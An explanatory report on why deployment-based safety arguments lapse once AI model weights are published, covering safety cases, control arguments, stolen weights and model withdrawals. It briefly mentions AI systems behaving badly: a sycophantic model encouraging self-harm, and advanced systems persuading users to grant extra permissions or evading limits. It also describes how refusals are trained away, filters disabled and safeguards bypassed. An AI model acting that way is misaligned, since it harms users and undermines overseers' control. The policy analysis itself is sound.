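# Why opportunity-based risk arguments lapse for open-weight AI models

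## What is an opportunity-based risk argument?

An opportunity-based argument holds that an AI model is safe because of the conditions in which it is deployed. The developer concedes or leaves open that the model could help cause some serious harm under the right conditions, but argues that those conditions are absent from the deployment. For instance, the model may have no internet connection, or software may screen users' requests. In an inability argument, the developer makes the stronger claim that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed.

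Developers can use either kind of argument when they decide whether and how to release a model. The choice matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and whoever has them can run the model and change it.

### General and specific ability

The distinction behind the two arguments comes from philosophical work on action and free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains it with the example of a trained tennis player. When she stands at the service line with a racket and ball, she has everything she needs to serve, so she has the specific ability to serve. If she is miles from the nearest court without a racket, she loses that specific ability but keeps the general ability, since she has trained to serve and has done it many times.

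She has lost the opportunity. Kittle (2022) argues in *On General and Non-General Abilities* that having a general ability does not entail having an opportunity to exercise it, and that the two together yield the ability to act here and now. Kittle draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that the word "can" has three uses. Sometimes it ascribes only an ability, sometimes only an opportunity, and sometimes both. A British citizen "can" apply for a British passport in the second sense, even if they are unable to fill in the form.

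Statements about AI have the same ambiguity. "This model cannot break into a bank's network" may mean that the model lacks the skill, or only that it has no network connection. In the second case, the statement is true only while the model stays disconnected.

Kittle adds that general abilities differ in the range of circumstances they cover, and gives the example of two imaginary people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards. Marvin can do it only while one particular song is playing, Margot can do it to any music, and neither can do it in silence. Both still have the general ability when they are in a quiet room, but an examiner who tested them only in quiet rooms would wrongly conclude that neither had it. A claim that someone or something cannot do a task is therefore always relative to a set of circumstances, and the wider the set, the stronger the claim. For a downloadable model,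 the set must include any circumstances its future users could realistically arrange.

### Capability, affordance, scaffold and safeguard

Applying these ideas to software takes some care, because the encyclopedia uses the word "ability" only for agents and their actions, so a glass has a disposition to break but no abilities. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, avoid this problem by staying neutral on whether models are agents. They point out that people already talk about what a particle detector is able to detect, and that an account of model capabilities can build on that ordinary usage. They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried" (the scare quotes are theirs). Like the tennis player's general ability, a capability in this sense is what a model can do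 given suitable conditions, whether or not it has them now.

It also matters which parts of a system count as the model and which as background conditions. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which the weights and architecture fix. This function takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores each token that might come next. They count everything else as background conditions, including the procedure for choosing a token from the scores, the instructions a company inserts before the user's first message, the filters on inputs and outputs, and any outside program that runs code the model has written. This boundary suits questions about release rather well, because someone who downloads the model gets the core function and can replace the background conditions.

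AI researchers have adopted the term "affordance" for the conditions that let a model act. The psychologist J. J. Gibson used it in 1979 for what things offer to those who might act on them, such as an apple's edibility or a trail's walkability. In AI it has come to mean a resource or channel that a model can use to act, such as a browser, a permission or computing time.

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues build on this idea with two terms that closely match the tennis player example. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. A chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation but has no contextual capabilities. On this account, extra affordances expand a system's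 contextual capabilities without changing its absolute capabilities.

Opportunity-based arguments can easily miss what Sharkey and colleagues call reachable capabilities. These include what a system could do with affordances it does not yet have but could obtain from its current position. A developer who lists only the tools it has supplied will leave these capabilities out. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but has a web browser, so it could find an online calculator to do the sum.

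In a paper on how humans might lose control of AI systems, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's affordances from its permissions, which are its authorisations to use those affordances. A system may be able to read a social media site but lack permission to post there, or it may have permission to post but no connection to the site. The distinction matters little for an argument about releasing a model, because whoever runs the model decides on both.

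Suppose a developer offers a model that can write working code, but only through a plain chat window with no terminal, the text interface for running commands on a computer. The model has the capability to write a program but no means of running it. Connecting a terminal gives it an affordance. Software that feeds error messages back to the model, keeps notes on what has failed and starts another attempt until the program works is a scaffold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give a simpler example, a calculator app that improves a model's performance in mathematics. None of these additions changes the model's weights.

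A safeguard, by contrast, is a measure meant to prevent harm. The developer of the coding model might add a filter outside the weights to catch requests for malicious software, or might change the weights by training the model to decline those requests.

Even if the model in this example has no terminal, a user can copy the program out of the chat window and run it at home. Withholding the terminal restricts only what the model does by itself, so a developer worried about misuse also needs to control what text reaches the user.

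CapCapability and affordance are not always easy to separate. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a model with no skill at cyberattacks may show some once its instructions include the documentation for attack software, because models can learn from material in their prompts. Some of what users supply will let a model use skills it already has, and some will teach it new ones. A claim about the model alone has to allow for both.

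### Four families of safety argument

Developers and regulators have started to borrow a format for such arguments, the safety case, from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a developer's step-by-step argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for one stated setting, called its operational context. For an AI system, that context is mainly who can access the model and how.

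In their illustrative case, the objective is a probability below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. The scope is a model that anyone with a free online account can reach through a programming interface, while a second AI system watches for violations and passes suspected ones to staff. Any conclusion applies only to that arrangement, so someone who wants to publish the model's weights has to make a new case, even if the model has not changed.

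*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that could go into a safety case into four categories, and introduces them with the question of why a robber will not steal a diamond.

One way to argue that a diamond is safe from a robber is to show that the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk. The diamond is then safe from this robber even if it is lying on an open table. This is an inability argument. For AI systems, Clymer and colleagues require that the system be unable to cause a catastrophe in any setting it could realistically be in, including on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power. Their example of a model free of restrictions is one that somebody has open-sourced.

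The diamond may also be safe because the robber is in jail. This robber might well manage the theft if free, so the diamond's safety depends on the walls. Clymer and colleagues call this family of arguments "control", and it is what this report means by an opportunity-based argument. Like an inability argument, a control argument concerns what the system can bring about, but it also depends on restrictions that the developer imposes. Clymer and colleagues list secure model weights among its prerequisites, and a model already on a public download page plainly does not meet that requirement.

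In a trustworthiness argument, an AI system might be able to cause harm but consistently behaves as its developers intend, like a robber who could take the diamond but does not. In a deference argument, people accept an AI adviser's judgement that another system is safe because the adviser is credible enough, like the head of a security service who vouches for the diamond.

Safeguards can support different kinds of risk argument. A filter placed around a model supports a control argument, because it constrains the model from outside. Training a model to decline dangerous requests supports a trustworthiness argument, because the model may still have the capability and the claim is about how it will behave. A company that cites "our safeguards" may therefore be making two arguments at once, and they could fail for different reasons.

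Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on the families in order as systems grow stronger, starting with inability and moving on to control, trustworthiness and finally deference. They rated tests for dangerous capabilities, the main evidence for inability, as strong and practical to collect but hard to scale, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those capabilities. If they are right, developers will want to move from inability to control just as their models become more useful, but a developer who intends to publish weights may be unable to do so.

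### From closed to open

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or another provider controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, users can have their own copy. Several levels of access lie between a model that never leaves the company and one that anybody can copy. The table adapts a scale that Bengio and colleagues use, and splits downloads into gated and free.

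| Who has access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Users of an app | Send requests through the provider's own application | Midjourney v7 |
| Users of a programming interface | Send requests from their own software and build the model into it | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Users of hosted fine-tuning | Train the model further on their own data, through the provider's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
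| Anyone who passes a gate | Download the weights after giving details or accepting terms | Apertus 1.5 |
| Anyone | Download the weights freely | DeepSeek R1 |

Developers lose control gradually along this scale. With a programming interface, outsiders can already connect the model to tools and build a scaffold around it, so an argument that relies on the model having no terminal is already weak before anyone downloads the model. But the provider still runs every request on its own machines and can filter and monitor them. Hosted fine-tuning lets customers change the model's behaviour, still on the provider's machines. The developer loses the most control when people can download the model and run it elsewhere.

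A gate restricts the use of an open-weight model less than the word suggests. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that users of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, often pass a gate just by agreeing to share a username and email address with the model's author, though some model authors ask for more information or for agreement to particular terms. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss family of open models, describes a gate that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. These records and agreements may be useful to the developer afterwards, but they don't withhold any affordance from someone who has the file.

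One model can also occupy several steps at once. Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen3-32B and also sells hosted fine-tuning and dedicated deployment of the model through its cloud service, an arrangement that *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) examines. Any filters Alibaba runs on that service could support an opportunity-based argument about it, but they don't affect the copies that other people run.

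"Open-weight" implies less than "open source", which usually means that the developer has also released training code and data under a permissive licence. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models generally do not count as open source because they have restrictive licence conditions and come without training code. For safety arguments, the weights and enough information to use them matter most. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) includes both in its definition of an open-weight model, which requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input.

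Even then, people cannot always run a model they can download. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, meaning that a component is available, from access, meaning that people have what they need to use it. They estimate that the processors for running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally cost $200,000 or more, while small models derived from DeepSeek R1 can run on a personal computer. Renting machines in the cloud is often easier. Cost does limit opportunity, but the market sets it and the developer cannot adjust it after release.

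### The thesis in two forms

The weak form of the thesis is that a developer's deployment limits lapse once the weights are public, because whoever runs a copy decides what that copy may use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes matching access to a model's capabilities, takes this position. It argues that a host can monitor usage, update safeguards and revoke access, but can do none of these things to a downloaded copy.

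The weak form of the claim is that publishing a model rules out control arguments, one of the four families, but not arguments from trustworthiness or deference. The strong form is that only inability arguments remain after publication. To defend the strong form, someone has to show that trustworthiness and deference arguments also fail, perhaps because users can retrain a published model out of its good behaviour.

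Arguments that fit none of the four families also challenge the strong form. Sharkey and colleagues, for instance, would allow open-sourcing if an audit demonstrates that the risks are sufficiently small, which is a looser standard than inability. A developer might try to meet it by showing that equally capable models are already public, or that attackers would still face obstacles that never depended on the developer, such as obtaining laboratory materials. If either kind of evidence can justify a release by itself, that refutes the strong form but not the weak form.

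## Why do opportunity-based arguments lapse when weights are published?

The weak form of the thesis is that a developer's deployment limits lapse once the weights are public. The easiest way to check it is to write the argument out in steps.

### The argument step by step

Take a company that offers a model through its own app. Let W be the model's weights and H the harm in question. A stands for the affordances the company has chosen for the model, including any limits on their use. The company's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

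1. With the affordances in A and no others, W cannot cause H.
2. Every running copy of W has the affordances in A and no others, because the company decides what the model gets.
3. Therefore, no running copy of W can cause H.

The argument is valid, so the conclusion must be true if both premises are. The company can support the first premise by testing the model under the conditions in A, and the second by showing that it controls the servers. A real safety case would replace "cannot" with a low probability, but the steps would be the same.

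Publishing the weights makes the second premise false, because people who download W can run it in any arrangement they can put together. The first premise is unaffected, since the test results under A have not changed. But it covers only copies run under A, so without the second premise it does not support a conclusion about every running copy.

The conclusion may still be true, since the model may be harmless in anybody's hands, but the company no longer has an argument for it. This report therefore describes the argument as lapsed rather than refuted.

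To replace it, the company needs a broader claim. Let F be the collection of all sets of affordances that a user could feasibly assemble. The company must now show that for every set A′ in F, W with A′ cannot cause H. The first premise does not imply this claim because it covers only A. If outsiders could reproduce the company's own setup, then A belongs to F and the broader claim implies the first premise.

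In terms of test scores, let s(W, A) be the model's success rate at some dangerous task, and let T be the rate at which the company would consider the model dangerous. For the hosted model, the company has to show that s(W, A) is below T. For the published model, it has to show that s(W, A′) is below T for every A′ in F. Users can also change the weights, so strictly the company must consider altered versions of W as well.

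The result depends heavily on what "feasibly" covers. If F included everything that unlimited money could buy, hardly any capable model would pass. Clymer and colleagues suggest a more practical standard: a developer's testers should be competitive with the people who might misuse the model. To show this, the developer first has to work out who those people might be, what resources they are likely to have and how motivated they are. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) addresses this task specifically for open-weight models.

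F can also include things a developer might not think of as affordances. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that the holder of a downloaded copy can combine it with other models, compress it so that it needs fewer computing resources, or build it into an autonomous agent with tools. The developer doesn't have to cooperate or even know.

The lapse matters partly because restricting opportunity is a convenient way to manage risk. Stix and colleagues recommend it for preventing loss of human control over AI systems, in part because researchers do not agree on which capabilities would make such a loss possible, or at what level. A developer who restricts a model's affordances and permissions can largely avoid that question. Stix and colleagues advise asking whether the model needs each affordance for its task, and then granting the fewest permissions that will do. But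 only someone who controls the model's affordances and permissions can follow this advice. After the weights are published, that person is the user, and the developer has to answer the question about capabilities.

### What happens to each restriction

Hosted deployments usually combine several restrictions. The table shows who enforces each one and what remains of it once people have their own copies.

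| Restriction | Who enforces it when the model is hosted | What is left after release |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The developer, in its own app; customers of a programming interface can add their own | Users connect what they like |
| Scaffold | The same | Users can write one or download one |
| Permissions | The developer or the business that deploys the model | Users set them |
| Rate limits | The provider's servers | Only the speed of the user's hardware |
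| User checks | The provider, when someone opens an account | At most, a form on the download page |
| Monitoring | The provider's software and staff | The developer sees nothing of private use |
| Outside filters | The provider, on each request and reply | Users can leave them out |
| Trained refusals | The provider, which controls any further training | They come with the weights, but users can train them away |

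Tools and permissions are the simplest cases. Withholding access to email, an example from Stix and colleagues, effectively restricts a hosted model, but a user who downloads the model can remove that restriction by connecting an email account. Other organisations can still refuse permissions, for example when a website blocks an account, but the model's developer doesn't control those decisions.

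Scaffolds are harder to reason about because people keep inventing better ones. Clymer and colleagues accept that a developer's testers will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task, and they suggest two responses. The developer can show a margin of safety: the model falls so far short of the dangerous task that better scaffolds are unlikely to make up the difference. Or it can track progress in scaffolding and withdraw the model if better scaffolds make it dangerous. Clymer and colleagues note that the second option requires secure weights, so the developer of an open-weight model can use only the first.

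A rate limit caps how many requests a user can send in a given time. It does little to prevent a harm that takes one good answer, but it can greatly hinder an attacker who needs thousands of messages or many attempts at the same problem. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* lists rate limits among the controls that a developer loses over a downloaded copy, along with the ability to detect unusual activity and investigate abuse.

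User checks and monitoring both depend on requests passing through one place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company that hosts a model can verify who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its usage policy, whereas nobody can generally monitor an open-weight model centrally. Monitoring can catch things that a filter on single requests would miss. For example, ten questions that each look innocent may look suspicious together if one account sends them all in one afternoon, and only the provider is in a position to notice this.

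Casper and colleagues consider external filters very valuable to publish alongside a model's weights, presumably because many people who build products on an open model want to block harmful requests too. But they also say that anyone who has the model can trivially disable the filters. Published filters therefore can't support a safety argument about malicious users.

A case from July 2026 shows the practical effect of a filter staying with the provider. An attacker used autonomous AI agents to break into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The agents later turned out to be running on OpenAI's models, the German broadcaster DW reported. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to use leading hosted models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards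 blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines and finished the analysis.

Their purpose was defensive, but someone with a harmful purpose could have run the same file, with no provider to block the requests. The case does not measure how much harm filters prevent, since GLM-5.2 and the hosted models are different models. Hugging Face also stresses that the experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

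Unlike the other entries in the table, trained refusals are part of the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets them, but users can train them away. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make the process burdensome. They also report that people have deliberately disabled the safeguards in thousands of open-weight text models. Someone who lacks the skill to remove the refusals can therefore look for a copy from which somebody else has removed them.

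Refusals still have some effect. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove them, and are mainly concerned about highly motivated malicious actors. Discouraging casual users could considerably reduce common, small-scale harms such as abusive messages, but it would help much less against harms that a single determined group could cause.

The strong form of the thesis is that only inability arguments remain after publication. Clymer and colleagues list secure weights as a prerequisite for trustworthiness arguments too, including arguments from trained refusals. Even thorough testing of a model's behaviour covers only the version tested, and users may run another. Deference arguments have the same problem, because an AI adviser's assurance that the published model behaves well also applies only to the unaltered version.

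### An example with three deployments

In a hypothetical example, a company tests a model on a task that stands in for a serious cyberattack and considers the model dangerous if it succeeds in at least 50% of attempts. The model succeeds in 5% of attempts with no tools, 20% with a web browser, and 60% with a terminal and a good scaffold. The company is considering three ways to deploy it.

| Deployment | Who chooses the affordances | Success rate that counts | Result |
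|---|---|---|---|
| The company's chat app, no tools | The company | 5% | Passes |
| The company's app with a browser | The company | 20% | Passes |
| Open-weight release | Each user | 60% | Fails |

The weights are identical in all three rows. The open release fails because users can choose any of the three arrangements, including the one that crosses the threshold. One user with that third arrangement is enough to cause the harm, and terminals and scaffolds are ordinary tools for programmers. The average success rate across all downloads is therefore the wrong measure, even though it could easily be below 20% if most users never attach a terminal.

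The company might not know about the 60%. If it never planned to offer a terminal, it had no need to test the hosted model with one, and the highest score in its records would be 20%. That figure is accurate for the app with a browser, but if the company cited it to support an open release, it would be wrongly assuming that the figure applies to every setup.

If the model's success rate with a terminal and scaffold were instead 35%, and no user could feasibly do better, the open release would pass. The company would be making an inability argument, because it would no longer be relying on anything it withheld.

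If the company offered an API, it could not rely on the 20% figure there either, because customers could connect their own terminal and scaffold. It would have to show that its filters and monitoring bring the 60% figure below the threshold.

The percentages in the example are for single attempts, but attackers may get more than one. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 51% for 14 attempts at 5% each, and 59% for four attempts at 20% each. So even the chat app passes only if something limits the number of attempts, such as a rate limit or staff who close suspicious accounts. Attempts are rarely independent, because a model that fails for lack of some knowledge will probably fail again for the same reason, and a failed attack may alert the victim. Still, a user with a downloaded copy can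 practise in private as often as their hardware allows.

### Stolen weights

The second premise of the hosted argument, that the company decides what every copy gets, implicitly assumes that nobody else has a copy. If someone steals the weights, the premise becomes false, just as it would if the company had published them, and the thief can run the model without the company's restrictions. The company may not find out for some time, and until then it would keep relying on an argument that had already lapsed.

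As far as is publicly known, the assumption has held so far. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They are less confident about the future. The most advanced closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which makes them attractive targets, and research suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, but others have made no public commitment. Bengio and colleagues think developers could make some of the necessary improvements fairly quickly, but that others, such as securing the hardware supply, would probably take years.

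Companies are spending money and effort to keep the assumption true. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own staff. Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building that other employees cannot enter. Anthropic has also told investors that people using false identities have applied for jobs there, and that it expects more of them. These measures protect many kinds of trade secrets, but in a safety case they are also part of the evidence for the second premise.

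A developer can calculate how much the argument depends on preventing theft. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case sets a target of less than a one-in-ten-million chance of a mass-casualty event per year. If the chance of theft is 1% per year, also an invented number, the chance that a theft leads to such an event would have to be below one in 100,000, even if the hosted service itself added no risk. A company could claim that for a weak model, but the claim would be hard to defend for a model that needs strict controls, since such a model could do serious damage without them.

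Theft and publication carry somewhat different risks. A thief may keep the weights secret, so fewer people would have them than after a public release. But a group able to rob a leading AI company probably has more money and skill than a typical downloader. Bengio and colleagues also note that the stolen model is likely to be more capable than the open ones, since closed models are ahead on average, and that thieves would not face the commercial and legal pressures that encourage companies to deploy models safely.

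The second premise could also fail while the company still has the only copy of the weights. Stix and colleagues warn that more advanced systems might persuade poorly informed users to give them extra affordances or permissions, or might find their own ways around the limits. The company would then not be the only one deciding which affordances and permissions the model gets.

### The reply that hosted models are vulnerable too

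Critics of restrictions on open models reply that hosted models have similar weaknesses. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that further training can remove the safeguards from any model that a company lets customers fine-tune, not only open-weight ones. Gomes cites experiments in which researchers did this to both Llama-2, which anyone can download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could reach only through OpenAI's interface. Casper and colleagues accept the point and add that users can sometimes get harmful output from either kind of model just by wording their requests in certain ways. Bengio and colleagues report that such attacks succeed less often than they used to but still at a fairly high rate.

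Good evidence supports this reply, and it weakens the case of a company that treats hosting as proof of safety. The company has to show that its restrictions work against people trying to get past them. If its case rests only on trained refusals, and customers can fine-tune the model without supervision, its argument may be hardly stronger than the same argument for an open model. The break-in at Hugging Face is further reason for caution, since it came from models that were not available for download.

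But the reply does not make the argument work for open-weight models. If hosted restrictions often fail, that is a reason to doubt safety cases for hosted models, but it doesn't give the publisher of an open model any control over what users do with it. The reply also applies to only part of the table above, because fine-tuning through an interface can remove a model's refusals but not the provider's rate limits, monitoring or outside filters.

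The provider can also respond to the fine-tuning itself, because the training runs on its machines. It can inspect the data a customer submits, test the resulting model and decline to run it. Casper and colleagues list monitoring of fine-tuning services as one available way to manage risk. The customer never receives the weights, so they cannot pass the altered model on. A provider may use these controls badly or not at all, but the publisher of an open model does not have them.

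Gomes also expects that if governments restrict open models without providing a supervised alternative, users will move to unofficial channels and foreign providers, where oversight is weaker, and countries without much computing power will become more dependent on those that have it. These could be good reasons to publish a model's weights. A developer who published for those reasons would be accepting some risk in exchange for the benefits, and would still need evidence of how large that risk is when users choose the tools.

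## Why can hosted access be withdrawn but published weights cannot?

The developer of a hosted model can still correct a mistake after launch. It may discover that the model can cause a harm it had ruled out, or that users have found a way around a filter. It can then restrict the deployment until its safety argument holds again, or shut the model off while it looks for a better argument. The publisher of an open-weight model may make the same discovery, but by then other people have copies that it cannot withdraw.

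### What a host can change

A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can change it for everyone at once. If the provider removes a tool, tightens a permission or restores an older version, the change applies to every user's next request without anyone installing anything.

A downloaded model runs without contacting its publisher. Weights are only numbers and can't check for updates as many programs do, so a corrected version reaches only the people who choose to download it. The publisher can remove the model from its download page, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it and sharing it.

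Copies also change as they spread. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times in different countries. Correcting the original does not correct these altered versions. Researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from the weights alone, which could help a publisher find the descendants of a faulty model, but finding a copy doesn't enable the publisher to change or withdraw it.

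Two OpenAI models illustrate the difference. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosts. Casper and colleagues recount that outside evaluators then found that the new version was excessively sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same if a similar fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. The number of users is probably much smaller, since one team may download the same file many times, but a few copies are enough to keep a model in circulation.

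People on different sides of the debate about open models accept that published weights cannot be withdrawn. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which looks for a middle way between open and closed models, says developers cannot recall open-weight models after release. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls release irreversible, although the company publishes weights itself and considers safe open-weight models a public good.

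A host can also act quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping the jobs that run on the company's research computers, such as tests and the sampling of model output for training. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (November 2026), monitoring software sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the system checks its permission and refuses. The delay comes from a temporary store of earlier permissions, which OpenAI is trying to speed up. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses every request from the jobs it covers.

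The 35 seconds apply to research jobs, not to customers' use of ChatGPT. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI says it already has other ways to take its public services offline. But someone who runs gpt-oss-120b at home doesn't use OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can't cut off their access.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government caused a much larger withdrawal in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

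Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered people inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. 9to5Mac reported that existing Fable 5 sessions would end with an error and new ones would run on another model.

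The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. In response to these prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. It now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June. Access returned on 1 July. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls this a fragile truce.

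If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, it could still have stopped distributing them on 12 June and released the new classifier later that month. But anyone who downloaded the model in those three days could have kept using it without the classifier.

The episode is good evidence that a host can withdraw a widely used model within hours and return it in a changed form, but it provides little evidence that the withdrawal prevented any harm. Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a worrying bypass that led to a harmful result. It also objected that a narrow potential bypass did not justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that judgement, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern for outsiders to weigh against it.

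The order also raised questions about who decides on a withdrawal. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the government's new arrangements as a de facto licensing system, whose framework the government had still not published in October. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can also reduce the risks of open models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

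### Attempts to recall published weights

Microsoft tried to take back published weights in April 2024. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia had released WizardLM-2, which they described as among the best open language models at the time. Within hours, the company deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face. Android Authority reported that the team apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxicity (abusive or offensive output).

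Several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to the same two sites. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now effectively remove it from the internet. At least one company, OctoAI, also kept offering it. OctoAI ran open models for customers and had put WizardLM-2 on its service almost as soon as it came out. After Microsoft withdrew the model, OctoAI still invited people to try it under another name and published toxicity test results for it.

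Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because of a missing test, which does not mean the model was dangerous. Copies survived even though the conditions for a recall were about as good as a publisher could hope for. Microsoft noticed the problem within hours, wanted the model back and could delete the original files.

In a later case, a platform, rather than the developers, removed the models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the image-model sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. 404 Media had earlier shown that people used the site to create nonconsensual pornography. Civitai gave uploaders short notice before removing the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord to archive them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face.

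The advance notice probably made copying easier, but Microsoft gave no notice and had the same problem. People also learn from any public recall which file is about to become scarce.

Recalls may still be useful despite these cases. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service to a model can make it much less accessible, even though nobody can reliably stop the use of existing copies. Many users would not bother to look for a re-uploaded file, and many use open models through a cloud company, which could drop the model if the publisher asked. The two cases also attracted reporters because the copies survived, whereas an unpopular model might disappear quietly after its publisher deletes it. But a safety argument can't rely on that, because people would want to keep a model that is unusually good at something harmful.

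### How much difference withdrawal makes

As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model contributes to 0.1 harmful incidents a day. If the model is hosted, and its developer discovers the hazard on day 30 and shuts the model off on day 31, the expected number of incidents is 0.1 × 31, or about 3. If the weights are published and people use copies for three years, the expected number is 0.1 × 1,095, or about 110.

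The second number depends heavily on the assumption that the rate stays the same for three years. It might well fall, as users move to newer models and potential victims repair the weaknesses that the old one exploits. If the rate starts at 0.1 a day and halves every h days, the expected number of incidents after t days is

0.1 × (h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/h)).

If the rate halved every six months, there would be about 26 incidents over three years. The rate could instead rise, for instance if somebody published a better scaffold or a guide to misusing the model. If it doubled after the first year, the total would be about 183. If the publisher persuaded the main sites to delete the model on day 31, and this partial recall cut the rate by 80%, the total would be about 24.

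| Assumption | Expected incidents in three years |
|---|---|
| Hosted model, shut off on day 31 | 3 |
| Open model, constant rate | 110 |
| Open model, rate halves every six months | 26 |
| Open model, rate doubles after one year | 183 |
| Open model, deletion cuts the rate by 80% from day 31 | 24 |

Under all of these assumptions, the open model causes at least several times as many incidents as the hosted one. The original comparison of 3 with 110 makes the size of the gap look much more certain than it is. Deleting the files is still worth doing, even though it is incomplete.

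The calculation also leaves out the incidents caused by people who switch to another model after a hosted one goes offline, as some of those misusing it will. Such switching was a serious possibility in June 2026. Anthropic found that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 identified in the Amazon report, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, suspending Fable 5 did very little to limit what attackers could do with the reported technique.

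The calculation also doesn't distinguish between small incidents and catastrophes. For abusive messages, the total over three years is probably the right measure. For a single mass-casualty attack, the most important factor is whether it happens before the developer can react, since a shutdown on day 31 can't prevent an attack on day 5.

Finally, discovery takes up most of the time in these figures. At 0.1 incidents a day, cutting the shutdown from a day to 35 seconds prevents only about a tenth of an incident, whereas discovering the hazard on day 10 instead of day 30 prevents two. Seconds matter more when a model is acting by itself, which is why OpenAI built Control Room. For ordinary misuse, a company gains little from hosting if it can shut its model off in a minute but doesn't notice the problem for a year.

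### Limits of withdrawal

Withdrawing a model stops future use, but users keep what they have already received. Someone who obtained working attack code before the withdrawal still has it afterwards. Withdrawal therefore works best against harms that need continued access, such as a chatbot encouraging a vulnerable person to hurt themselves over many conversations. It works much less well when one good answer is enough to cause harm.

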